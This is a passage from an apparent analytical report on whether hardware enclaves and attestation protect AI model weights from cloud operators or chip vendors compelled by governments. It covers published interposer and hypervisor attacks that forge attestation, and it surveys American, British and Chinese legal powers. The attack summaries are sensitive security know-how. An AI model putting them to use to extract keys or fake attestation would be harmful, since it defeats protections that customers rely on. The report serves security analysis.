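Microsoft puts its own software layer inside the customer's encrypted virtual machine, between the operating system and the AMD hardware. The customer cannot request a report from the chip directly. Microsoft's layer requests one at startup and stores it, so a random number the developer sends later never reaches the chip. Any fresh evidence comes from the virtual TPM, which signs with a key that Microsoft certifies. When Eisoldt and colleagues did their study, Microsoft was developing an open-source version of this layer, OpenHCL, but had not yet put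 it into these offerings.

If compelled, Microsoft could write a version of the layer that copies out the customer's memory. AMD's chip would measure the altered code and report its hash correctly. But the customer has no source code to compute the right hash from, and would have to ask Microsoft whether the reported one was genuine. Customers would have the best chance of detecting the change if several of them compared hashes and found that one had a version nobody else did. Google's closed firmware creates the same problem.

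Amazon has the most open firmware of the clouds, and customers can check its measurement themselves, but the AMD report covers only that firmware. Amazon modifies each customer's disk image before launch and does not let the customer retrieve the result. It could add code to the operating system at this point without changing the signed report. In this respect, Amazon's customers have less evidence of tampering than customers of the other clouds.

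Google's TDX machines come closest to a complete chain. Their reports cover the kernel and its configuration, which lets a customer tell its own machine from a substitute. On the other four offerings, Eisoldt and colleagues found no way to give a machine a unique identity at launch, so an operator could swap in a tampered machine without the customer noticing.

Eisoldt and colleagues suggest that operators keep so much control because of legal pressure, operating needs and customers who worry more about each other than about the cloud. As an example of legal pressure they cite the US CLOUD Act, which can reach data that American companies store abroad. They offer no evidence that any government asked for these designs, and the practical reasons seem sufficient to explain them. They conclude that the offerings are, strictly speaking, superfluous, because their purpose was to remove the need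 to trust the operator. ANSSI still recommends them as an extra layer of defence against other customers and ordinary intrusions. Both positions are reasonable, but only Eisoldt and colleagues' assumption of an untrusted operator fits a company under legal compulsion.

Customers can avoid some of this. ANSSI found the situation better for enclaves that protect only part of an application, such as Intel's SGX, and says some clouds let customers control all the code in these enclaves. But dividing an existing application this way is hard, and SGX does not support graphics processors, which large models need. Customers who rent a whole physical server can also install a complete chain of their own, though this takes expert engineering.

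### Keys, checkers and other services

Unlike the developer in the example, who kept its own decryption key, many cloud customers keep theirs in the operator's key management service. The state then needs no attack, because it can order the operator to use or hand over the key, much as it would order the company to produce any other record. ANSSI warns that "bring your own key" arrangements, in which the customer generates the key and uploads it, do not solve this, because the operator still handles the key. The alternatives are for the customer to run its own key service or to use a separate provider that checks the attestation before it releases the key.

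Microsoft also offers a service, Microsoft Azure Attestation, that checks an attestation report for the customer and returns a signed verdict. The service runs in an SGX enclave, but its source code is closed, and Eisoldt and colleagues could confirm its measurement only against a value that Microsoft supplies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, calls it a proprietary black box whose signature customers have to trust. A state could order Microsoft to sign a favourable verdict on a machine that has no enclave, without involving AMD or Intel. Customers can use a different checker, but on Microsoft's AMD machines the evidence still comes through Microsoft's layer.

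Operators also sell "confidential" services, such as databases that supposedly run inside enclaves. ANSSI says that customers can never meaningfully attest these services and should be as cautious with them as with the ordinary versions. Many customers also run the operator's monitoring or configuration software inside their own virtual machines, which gives the operator another way to access those machines. Customers who remove this software lose some remote administration features.

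Every public cloud customer must also trust the operator about the machine's identity and location, according to slides by Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, for an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting. A developer that allowed its weights to run only in Ireland would have to take the operator's word that they were there.

### Attaching equipment to the server

Even when a customer brings its own software, keys and checker, the operator still has physical possession of the server. Vendors assume that the operator running the host software may be hostile, but they exclude physical attacks, so they rely on the same company to protect the hardware. ANSSI gives a malicious cloud provider as its example of a physical attacker.

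Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 showed how little physical access an attacker needs. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory, but on current servers the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's older consumer chips varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel dropped this variation to raise the amount of memory an enclave can use from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

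| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Readable access to SGX memory; broke SEV-SNP attestation on fully patched machines |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Keys that sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | An Intel device key; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

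The figures for Battering RAM come from SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, and the upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that someone with the stolen keys could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code unprotected. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

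TEE.fail matters most for the developer in the example. The team took the device key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, then used it to sign SGX and TDX reports for unprotected code. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language model front end outside any enclave while every check passed.

An operator could extract such a key from any suitable server it owns, without touching the one the developer is renting. It could then connect the developer to an unprotected machine and send a report signed with that key. Intel would not have to help or know. The result would look the same as a vendor's false certificate, but it would be harder to expose because the certificate and the chip would both be genuine. A developer with a list of the chips in the operator's data centre would find this one on it.

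On AMD, the team recovered keys belonging to software inside the virtual machine but not the chip's device key. But a customer's key may be enough to steal a model's weights, since one short key unlocks the whole set. Nobody is publicly known to have used these attacks to steal a developer's weights, or to have carried one out in a working cloud data centre.

### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD both answered that their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, announced no plans for a fix, and AMD gave the same answer on TEE.fail a month later. Intel declined to list Battering RAM and WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It said that an integrity feature on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail*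 (2025) lists those generations among those the later attack affects, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the encryption on current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Intel also advised relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and suggested that owners could identify their machines by the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues suggest a chip list like the developer's, limited to processors in secure places. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, note that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where, and call for "Proof of Cloud", cryptographic evidence that the hardware is in an identifiable provider's facility.

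These measures would stop someone who runs a server at home and claims that it is in a data centre, but probably not a compelled operator, which owns both the facility and the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, but the guards are there to stop burglars and dishonest technicians and would be little help against an attack by their own employer.

SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team named law enforcement among the attack's likely users, along with rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and people who tamper with memory modules before delivery. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, added large-scale government surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed, and said that the attack leaves no trace.

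An operator would still need a few people with laboratory skills, and it would have to hide the work from its own security staff, who look for unauthorised changes to servers. Redirecting a customer's connection would also mean altering systems that keep logs. But all this is probably much less work than writing altered processor firmware, and it leaves no signed file for outsiders to find.

### Attacks from the host software

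Two attacks from 2026 need no equipment. Fabricked, which researchers presented at the USENIX Security conference, exploits how AMD's processors route memory traffic during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious host read and write the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines and forge their attestation reports, and that it worked every time. TDXRay attacks Intel's TDX from the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, and its threat model is a malicious or compromised cloud operator. Its discoverers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025 because these companies publicly rely on enclaves to keep users' exchanges with AI models private.

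ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly bypassed enclave protections in the ten years since they appeared. For instance, they have injected unexpected interrupts to change what a protected program does, or paused it after every instruction to see what it leaks. The vendors do not claim to prevent some of these leaks.

Software flaws are less useful to a state than interposers because a vendor can often fix them, and a relying party can then refuse any machine whose report shows the old firmware version. This defense works only if the vendor knows about the flaw and publishes a fix. An operator that found a flaw itself, or received one from an intelligence agency, could use it until somebody else discovered it. Some flaws also survive updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed this for a flaw in AMD's Milan processors that exposed the seed behind their device keys.

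### Nitro Enclaves, where one company does everything

Amazon is both the vendor and the operator of Nitro Enclaves. It designs the hardware, owns the servers, writes the hypervisor that isolates the enclave from the rest of the customer's machine, and signs the attestation under its own root key. The FOSDEM talk *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* classes Nitro Enclaves as hypervisor-based for this reason. Eisoldt and colleagues left them out of their comparison because their study assumes an untrusted operator, which leaves nothing to test when the operator is also the vendor.

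A single order to Amazon could therefore cover actions that would require two companies elsewhere.

| Action | AMD or Intel enclave in a cloud | Nitro Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key and send the customer to an impostor | Vendor certifies, operator redirects | Amazon |
| Put altered firmware on one customer's server | Vendor signs, operator installs | Amazon |
| Give one customer false verification data | Vendor signs, operator delivers | Amazon |
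| Extract a device key with an interposer | Operator | Unnecessary, since Amazon holds the signing system |

The second company is a safeguard against the first three actions, because the state would have to compel both companies and keep this secret within them. The safeguard is weaker when both are American, and it doesn't protect against attacks the operator can carry out alone.

Amazon says it built Nitro so that its staff have no way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. That design would frustrate a demand for data, as encryption does on other clouds. But a state could order Amazon to change the design, and customers would have no independent signature to compare with Amazon's.

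The customer builds the image for a Nitro Enclave, and the attestation includes a hash of the whole image, so Amazon cannot secretly add code to it as it could to the disk of one of its confidential virtual machines. A customer who stays with Amazon therefore has to choose between a report that covers the whole program but that only Amazon vouches for, and one whose signature traces back to AMD's root key but that covers only the firmware.

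## Secret orders that could compel a company to help

To make a chip vendor or cloud operator deceive a relying party, a government needs a legal power that covers that kind of help. Congress designed most of the American powers for obtaining communications and records, which a cloud operator has and a chip vendor mostly does not. Compelled signing is different because the company would have to make something new and false for someone else to rely on. No public American statute mentions compelled signing, so an order would have to be based on general words such as "assistance". The court cases that came closest to this issue ended without a final ruling.

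### Section 702 directives

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets the US government collect foreigners' communications from companies in the United States without a warrant for each target. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their rules for choosing targets and handling data to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a federal court that sits in secret. The court's approval covers the whole programme for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

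The two officials can then send a directive to any "electronic communication service provider". One directive, quoted in an opinion by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2022), told a company, its subsidiaries and its employees to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, and to keep the work secret. The government would name the selectors (identifiers such as email addresses) as it went along. The statute also requires the company to disturb the target's service as little as possible.

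A company that objects can petition the surveillance court, which has 30 days to decide once it finds that the petition deserves full review. Either side can appeal to a special Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. A company that defies a court order to comply is in contempt. When Yahoo fought directives under a short-lived predecessor of section 702, the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day. The Court of Review ruled for the government in August 2008, and the public learned of the threatened fine only in 2014. A company that complies runs little legal risk. Section 702 bars lawsuits against companies for help they give under a directive, contrary to an article on Mondaq that claims companies answering FISA directives lack immunity.

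Section 702 lets the government target only foreign people and organisations that it reasonably believes are abroad. In the earlier example, it could target the evaluation institute abroad but not an American developer. The court currently approves collection on a few subjects, and one of them, foreign governments, would probably cover a state-run institute. The government could therefore use Section 702 more readily to get the institute's test questions than the developer's weights. If the developer were foreign and rented American servers, the government might be able to collect the weights too. Slides that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed stored data and file transfers among what the programme collected.

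It is less clear what "assistance" includes. In 2013 the *Guardian* reported, from the Snowden documents, that Microsoft had helped the National Security Agency get around the encryption on its Outlook.com chat service. Microsoft replied that it acted only in response to legal demands. In December 2017 ZDNet reported on written answers that officials had given Senator Ron Wyden that July. The officials claimed they could, without first asking the court, direct a company to help defeat encryption, but said they had so far never sought a court order forcing a company to alter its encryption. No published ruling has tested whether the claimed power extends to changing a product, let alone to signing a false certificate.

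### Whether the 2024 amendment reaches chip makers

In April 2024 Congress renewed section 702 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which widened the definition of a provider. The Dutch technology publication Techzine reported in 2026 that hardware manufacturers "now also explicitly fall within the scope of the law" and that secret orders can therefore compel Intel and AMD to cooperate with American intelligence.

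The definition contains no mention of manufacturers. As the U.S. Code's *Definitions* set out, it covers:

- (A) telecommunications carriers;
- (B) providers of electronic communication services, such as email;
- (C) providers of remote computing services;
- (D) "any other communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage;
- (E) "any other service provider" with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, except firms that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants;
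- (F) the officers, employees, custodians and agents of any of these.

RISAA added clause (E) and the word "custodian". Clause (E) omits the word "communication" before "service provider", and a firm with access to equipment qualifies even if it never sees a message.

Congress was responding to the government's defeat in the surveillance court. In 2022 the court ruled that an unnamed company did not have to obey a directive, because its services fell outside the old definition. The Court of Review agreed in 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* describes the release of both rulings, which were heavily redacted. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that outsiders widely believe the case concerned cloud computing data centres.

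Two weeks after the change became law, Senator Mark Warner entered the Senate Intelligence Committee's understanding of it in the Congressional Record. According to the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), Congress meant the new clause only for the type of company in that litigation, and the government planned to use it on an extremely small number of them. The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of these companies and a report every six months. This is good evidence of what the government intended in 2024, but courts give little weight to one committee's statement after the vote, and a later administration could withdraw the department's promise.

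Critics read the clause much more widely. The law firm ZwillGen argued that an earlier draft with similar wording would reach data centres, business landlords, shared offices and perhaps their cleaners. Congress then added the exceptions for hotels and similar places. Testifying on the next renewal, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress that the final version still vastly expanded the programme's potential reach (Goitein, 2026).

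The case for including a firm that sells processors starts from the statute's broad wording. Processors are equipment that transmits and stores communications. Intel and AMD also supply services, such as certificates and firmware updates, and Congress exempted restaurants but not manufacturers. Techzine also cites John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture, who notes that most modern Intel processors contain a Management Engine, a small computer that runs beneath the operating system and has its own network connection, and that AMD has an equivalent.

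But a seller normally gives up access to a chip when it sells it. The Management Engine's remote controls serve the administrators of whoever owns the machine, and no public evidence shows that Intel has a standing way in. Intel would have to sign altered firmware to create one, so the claim holds only if Intel has already given the help that an order would be needed to compel. ZwillGen (2023) explained that the surveillance court examined the unnamed company one service at a time. On that approach, Intel could be a provider for one service without being a provider for everything it sells. A firm that only sells processors is probably outside the definition, and Techzine's "explicitly" is wrong.

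**A firm that runs an attestation service** is a closer call. NVIDIA's and Microsoft's services receive reports over the internet, process them and return verdicts. Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any data sent over a wire, so the servers arguably store communications. Clause (C) may also fit, since the U.S. Code's *Definitions For Chapter* defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services". However, the company is a party to the exchange and does not carry messages for anyone else. It also holds little worth collecting. The government would want the service to issue a false verdict, and would have to argue that the verdict was "necessary" to collect a target's communications inside the enclave.

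Clause (C) has covered public cloud companies since 2008, so the government did not need RISAA to reach them. Only companies that supply space and power for other people's machines had a serious argument that the old definition excluded them, and clause (E) seems to have been aimed at such firms. Amazon both designs its own enclave system and rents it out, so the government can send it a directive as a cloud company without settling whether the law covers chip makers. The government would still have to show that the directive covered the particular help it wanted.

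### A law that expired while collection went on

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it twice for a few weeks while it argued over whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. The House voted in April to renew it until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate refused, by 47 votes to 52, to take up the bill. Seven Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, according to the blogger Locke Step in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that members then left for a recess.

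Collection continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had approved the year's rules in March, and a transitional provision keeps its orders in force until they expire on 17 March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He wanted a renewal soon so that companies would not start refusing to comply, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. Goitein is less worried about the March date because, she says, the government can extend the existing approval by filing for a new one, and the extension lasts until the court rules.

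Supporters tried to renew Section 702 before Democrats take over both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, urged colleagues to act early because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that privacy advocates were angry at Himes and Warner for pushing the renewal. Officials asked Congress to act by 9 December.

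No renewal had passed by early December. The defence bill was still pending on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared it would fail for the first time in decades. The future of clause (E) is therefore also undecided. One 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would repeal it, and another, listed by the tracking site Bill Sponsor, would end it and limit directives under it. A plain renewal would leave it unchanged. In the meantime, a company that already has a directive has good reason to keep obeying it, but one that received its first directive after June could argue that the government no longer had the power to issue it.

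### Older and narrower powers

Several American powers do not depend on section 702. Each reaches different companies and has its own rules on secrecy.

| Power | Who can receive the order | What it can require | Against whom | Secrecy and challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual FISA order | Carriers, landlords, custodians and other persons named in the order | Technical help with surveillance | A foreign power or its agent | Secret; surveillance court |
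| Stored-data warrant, extended by the CLOUD Act | Communication and remote computing providers | Stored data the company controls, in any country | Anyone whose data is probably evidence of a crime | A judge can forbid the company to tell the customer; the company can ask the court to cancel or narrow it |
| National security letter | Mainly communication providers | Customer and billing records | Anyone relevant to a terrorism or espionage inquiry | The FBI can impose silence; federal court |
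| All Writs Act order | Anyone close enough to the case | Help in carrying out another court order | Whoever the other order concerns | A judge can seal it; ordinary appeals |
| Defense Production Act order | Companies that supply what the government needs | Priority for a government contract | No target | No general ban on disclosure, though the contract may be classified; federal court |

An individual FISA order may be a better route to a chip vendor than RISAA. Congress created these orders in 1978, and they did not lapse in June. The government must persuade the surveillance court that a particular target is probably a foreign power or its agent, which should be easy if the target is an institute that a foreign government runs. The court can then require help from people who are not communication providers. Under the U.S. Code, it may direct "a landlord, custodian, or other person" to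 assist, and "other person" could include Intel or AMD.

The help must still be technical assistance with surveillance, and the order must keep interference with the company's service to a minimum. A 2003 case about the same words in the criminal wiretap law gives some idea of that limit. The FBI had made a company use its in-car emergency system to listen to passengers. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the company was an "other person" and could be made to help, but that the order was unlawful because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service, which was more than minimal interference. A vendor would argue that a false certificate defeats the only purpose of its certificates, and the government would reply that everyone else's certificates still worked.

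### Demands for stored data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether an American warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. A provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. This is the law European customers of American clouds most often worry about. It applies to any provider that American courts have jurisdiction over, which can include foreign companies that do enough business in the United States.

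A company can ask the court to cancel the demand if it concerns a foreigner abroad and complying would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. If the conflict is with any other country's law, the company must rely on judges' general willingness to weigh foreign interests.

The Act does not require anyone to be able to decrypt data. Under the Act, agreements with other countries may neither require providers to be able to decrypt nor prevent them from decrypting, and the Justice Department has described the whole Act as neutral on encryption. An operator can therefore comply by handing over encrypted weights, unless it also manages the customer's key. The government can then argue that the operator controls the readable data. Nothing in the Act would support an order to break into a running enclave or sign anything.

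National security letters cover even less information. The FBI can use one to get customers' names, addresses, length of service and billing records from a communication provider. It issues thousands of these letters a year without a judge's approval. Recipients can challenge a letter or its ban on disclosure, though the Ninth Circuit upheld the system of bans in 2017.

### The order to Apple in 2016

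The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their own jurisdiction, so it can only support some other lawful order, such as a search warrant. In 1977, the Supreme Court used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how close the company was to the matter, how much of a burden the order imposed and whether the FBI needed the help. It also noted that the company regularly used the same recording equipment.

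The nearest public precedent for compelled signing is a court order to Apple that followed the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, in which 14 people were killed. The FBI had a warrant for one attacker's work iPhone but not the passcode. The phone might have erased its data after ten wrong guesses, and it accepted only software that Apple had signed. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its operating system that would run only on that phone and let the FBI try passcodes quickly without triggering the erasure.

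Apple refused and asked the judge to cancel the order. It estimated that complying would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had never given courts such a power, that every police force would want the same software, and that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech under the First Amendment. The government replied that the order concerned one phone and that Apple was the only company whose signature the phone would accept. In a footnote, the government suggested that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, which would take less work.

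The judge never ruled, because the government asked for a postponement the day before the hearing and reported a week later that it had got into the phone with outside help. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had already refused a similar request, finding that Congress had considered giving the government this sort of power and had not done so. The government dropped its appeal in that case after someone supplied the passcode. No appeal court ruled on either the Brooklyn refusal or the first judge's order that Apple write and sign software.

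A vendor ordered to sign a false device certificate would have a weaker argument on burden than Apple had, because certifying a key takes one ordinary signature, whereas Apple would have needed weeks of engineering to comply. How closely Intel is connected to the case would depend on the facts. It may have sold the processor years ago, but the relying party still uses Intel's certificates when it checks the enclave.

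The vendor's argument would be stronger on the purpose of the signature. Apple's signature would have made a phone accept software for a search that a judge had approved and that the phone's owner, a county government, had agreed to. A false certificate would be meant to mislead an outside company or a foreign government into acting on it. Forcing a company to state a falsehood raises a more serious First Amendment problem than forcing it to write code. New York Telephone also performed a task that it already did for its own purposes, while no vendor has its own reasons to certify false keys. A court might still find that national security outweighed these objections, particularly in a sealed case with nobody arguing for the relying party.

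### Lavabit's private key

In its footnote in the Apple case, the government pointed to Lavabit, a small Texas email service that Edward Snowden used. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record information about one customer's connections. Lavabit encrypted its traffic, so the FBI demanded the site's private keys, which protected all of its roughly 400,000 customers. The owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect that customer's data himself, but the government refused. When the court ordered him to hand over the keys, he supplied them as eleven pages of tiny print that the FBI called illegible.

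The court then fined Levison $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy of the master key. He gave in after two days and shut down the company the next day, while a court order still prevented him from explaining why. In 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contempt because he had not properly raised his main objections in the lower court. It did not decide whether the surveillance laws allow the government to demand a master key.

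In the Lavabit case, a court compelled a company to surrender a private key that protected all its users, and punished it for delay. A chip vendor's intermediate key is similarly used to certify many chips. With a copy of it, a state could certify as many false device keys as it liked without the vendor's knowledge. Two differences favour the vendor. Lavabit carried the target's messages, so its key was directly useful for the surveillance the court had already approved, while Intel and AMD carry nobody's messages. A vendor that keeps its key in a hardware security module may also be unable to export it, though a court could then order the vendor to use the key instead. But Intel could not respond to an order by closing down, as Lavabit did.

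### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies accept government contracts that national defence requires, and fulfil them before other work. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the company to remove the limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so no court considered the threat.

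The Act is poorly suited to compelling a vendor to sign false certificates. The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and vendors do not supply false certificates. The government could use the Act to get processors before other customers, or perhaps to argue that a special firmware build is a variation on a vendor's normal work. The threat to Anthropic is more relevant as evidence of how the government bargains. The Pentagon was willing to threaten an American AI company with a law designed for production to change how its product behaved.

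### Britain's technical capability notices

British law is more explicit than American law about making a company change its product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, requiring it to build and maintain the ability to help with future warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection" that it has applied to communications or data, where practicable. A senior judge acting as a Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice, and the company needs permission to reveal that it exists. The company can ask the minister to review the notice, but since a 2024 amendment it may not make changes during the review that would reduce the help it can already give. It can also go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The notice can apply to companies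 outside Britain.

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple holds no key to backups under its Advanced Data Protection setting, so it would have had to redesign the feature to comply. Instead, it stopped offering the setting to British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal. The government tried to keep the case secret, but the tribunal ruled in April that its existence and the parties' names could be made public. In August the American Director of National Intelligence, then Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. The tribunal had planned to hear the case in early 2026 on assumed facts, because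 the government would not confirm the order.

Apple's response is useful evidence of how such orders might affect enclaves. Apple has a strong commercial interest in encryption, and it withdrew a feature from a whole country rather than secretly weaken it. The story leaked within weeks, and customers abroad learned of the demand from the press because Apple could not tell them. But withdrawal worked because the feature was optional. A vendor could hardly withdraw attestation from one customer without that customer noticing, and noticing is perhaps the best outcome the customer could hope for.

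As the Act is worded, a British notice could apply to a cloud operator that serves people in Britain. It could require the operator to remove encryption it controls, for instance in the startup software that some operators put inside a customer's virtual machine. It is more doubtful that a notice could cover the memory encryption in an AMD processor, because AMD's hardware applies that encryption, even though the operator switches it on. The Act's definition of an operator also includes someone who "provides" a telecommunications system, so it is about as unclear as under RISAA whether a chip company is covered. Arm is British but mostly has no device keys to misuse. The Act describes removing protection but does not mention forging evidence that the protection is still there.

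### China's intelligence and vulnerability laws

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help. Obstructing them can lead to a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The wording is broad enough to cover chip makers, and the law does not create a court like the American surveillance court where a company could object.

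Lawyers disagree about how much the text adds. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun gave Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, an opinion that Chinese law did not allow the authorities to order it to plant backdoors. Defenders point to the phrase "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion missed the point because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the Party and the security services, whatever the statute provides. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that foreigners overread Article 7, but that the correct reading makes little practical difference for much the same reason. Clarke and Daum's view seems the right one for a relying party to plan around, though nobody has published an order under the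 law that forced a company to forge a signature.

China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, are more specific. A supplier of network hardware or software must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a fix exists and giving details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had told the developers of Log4j, which is widely used software, about a serious flaw without promptly telling the ministry. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports passed from the ministry to bodies connected with China's intelligence service. Microsoft has linked the rules to greater use of undisclosed flaws by Chinese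 state hackers, though it could not prove the connection.

The Chinese rules let the state lawfully obtain enclave flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed, without asking the vendor to delay the fix. The United States has no such general rule. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that Intel had told some large customers, including Chinese companies, about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in its processors before it told the US government. A Chinese customer given the same warning today might have to pass it to the ministry within two days. An American vendor that warns Chinese customers early could therefore give Beijing the means to attack enclaves on American chips, without receiving any order from China.

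## Export controls, sanctions and the loss of attestation services

A government doesn't need a secret order if it only wants to cut off a foreign customer's access to an enclave, because it can openly forbid companies to supply that customer. The United States does this routinely, under much clearer legal powers than any it has to compel signing.

### American rules that can stop the supply

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Firmware is software, so BIS can require a licence for a firmware update as well as for a server.

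BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and government bodies that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Anyone in the world normally needs a licence to send a listed body an item the regulations cover, and BIS often reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

The regulations cover American products wherever they are, and many products made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can claim authority over a foreign chip if American technology or software went into making it, or if the factory uses equipment that depends on them, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. In 2020 BIS used the rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed itself. BIS could therefore also block production of an enclave processor that a country designed itself to avoid relying on Intel and AMD.

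The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions. When it puts a person or organisation on its main list, Americans must freeze any of that party's property they hold and may not provide it with goods or services. A cloud account is a service, so sanctions directly require American providers to end it.

Export rules did not previously cover cloud accounts. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A company barred from buying an American processor could often rent one in another country.

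BIS changed this in November 2026 with a rule that it says should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The rule applies when an advanced AI chip is going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates from a chip's speed. NVIDIA's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. An evaluation institute in one of these countries that rented a single server with eight H200s to test a model would use about 1 percent of the allowance.

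The rule also gives BIS power over chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre can need new permission for processors it installed long ago if it starts using them for a restricted customer. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's start on 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

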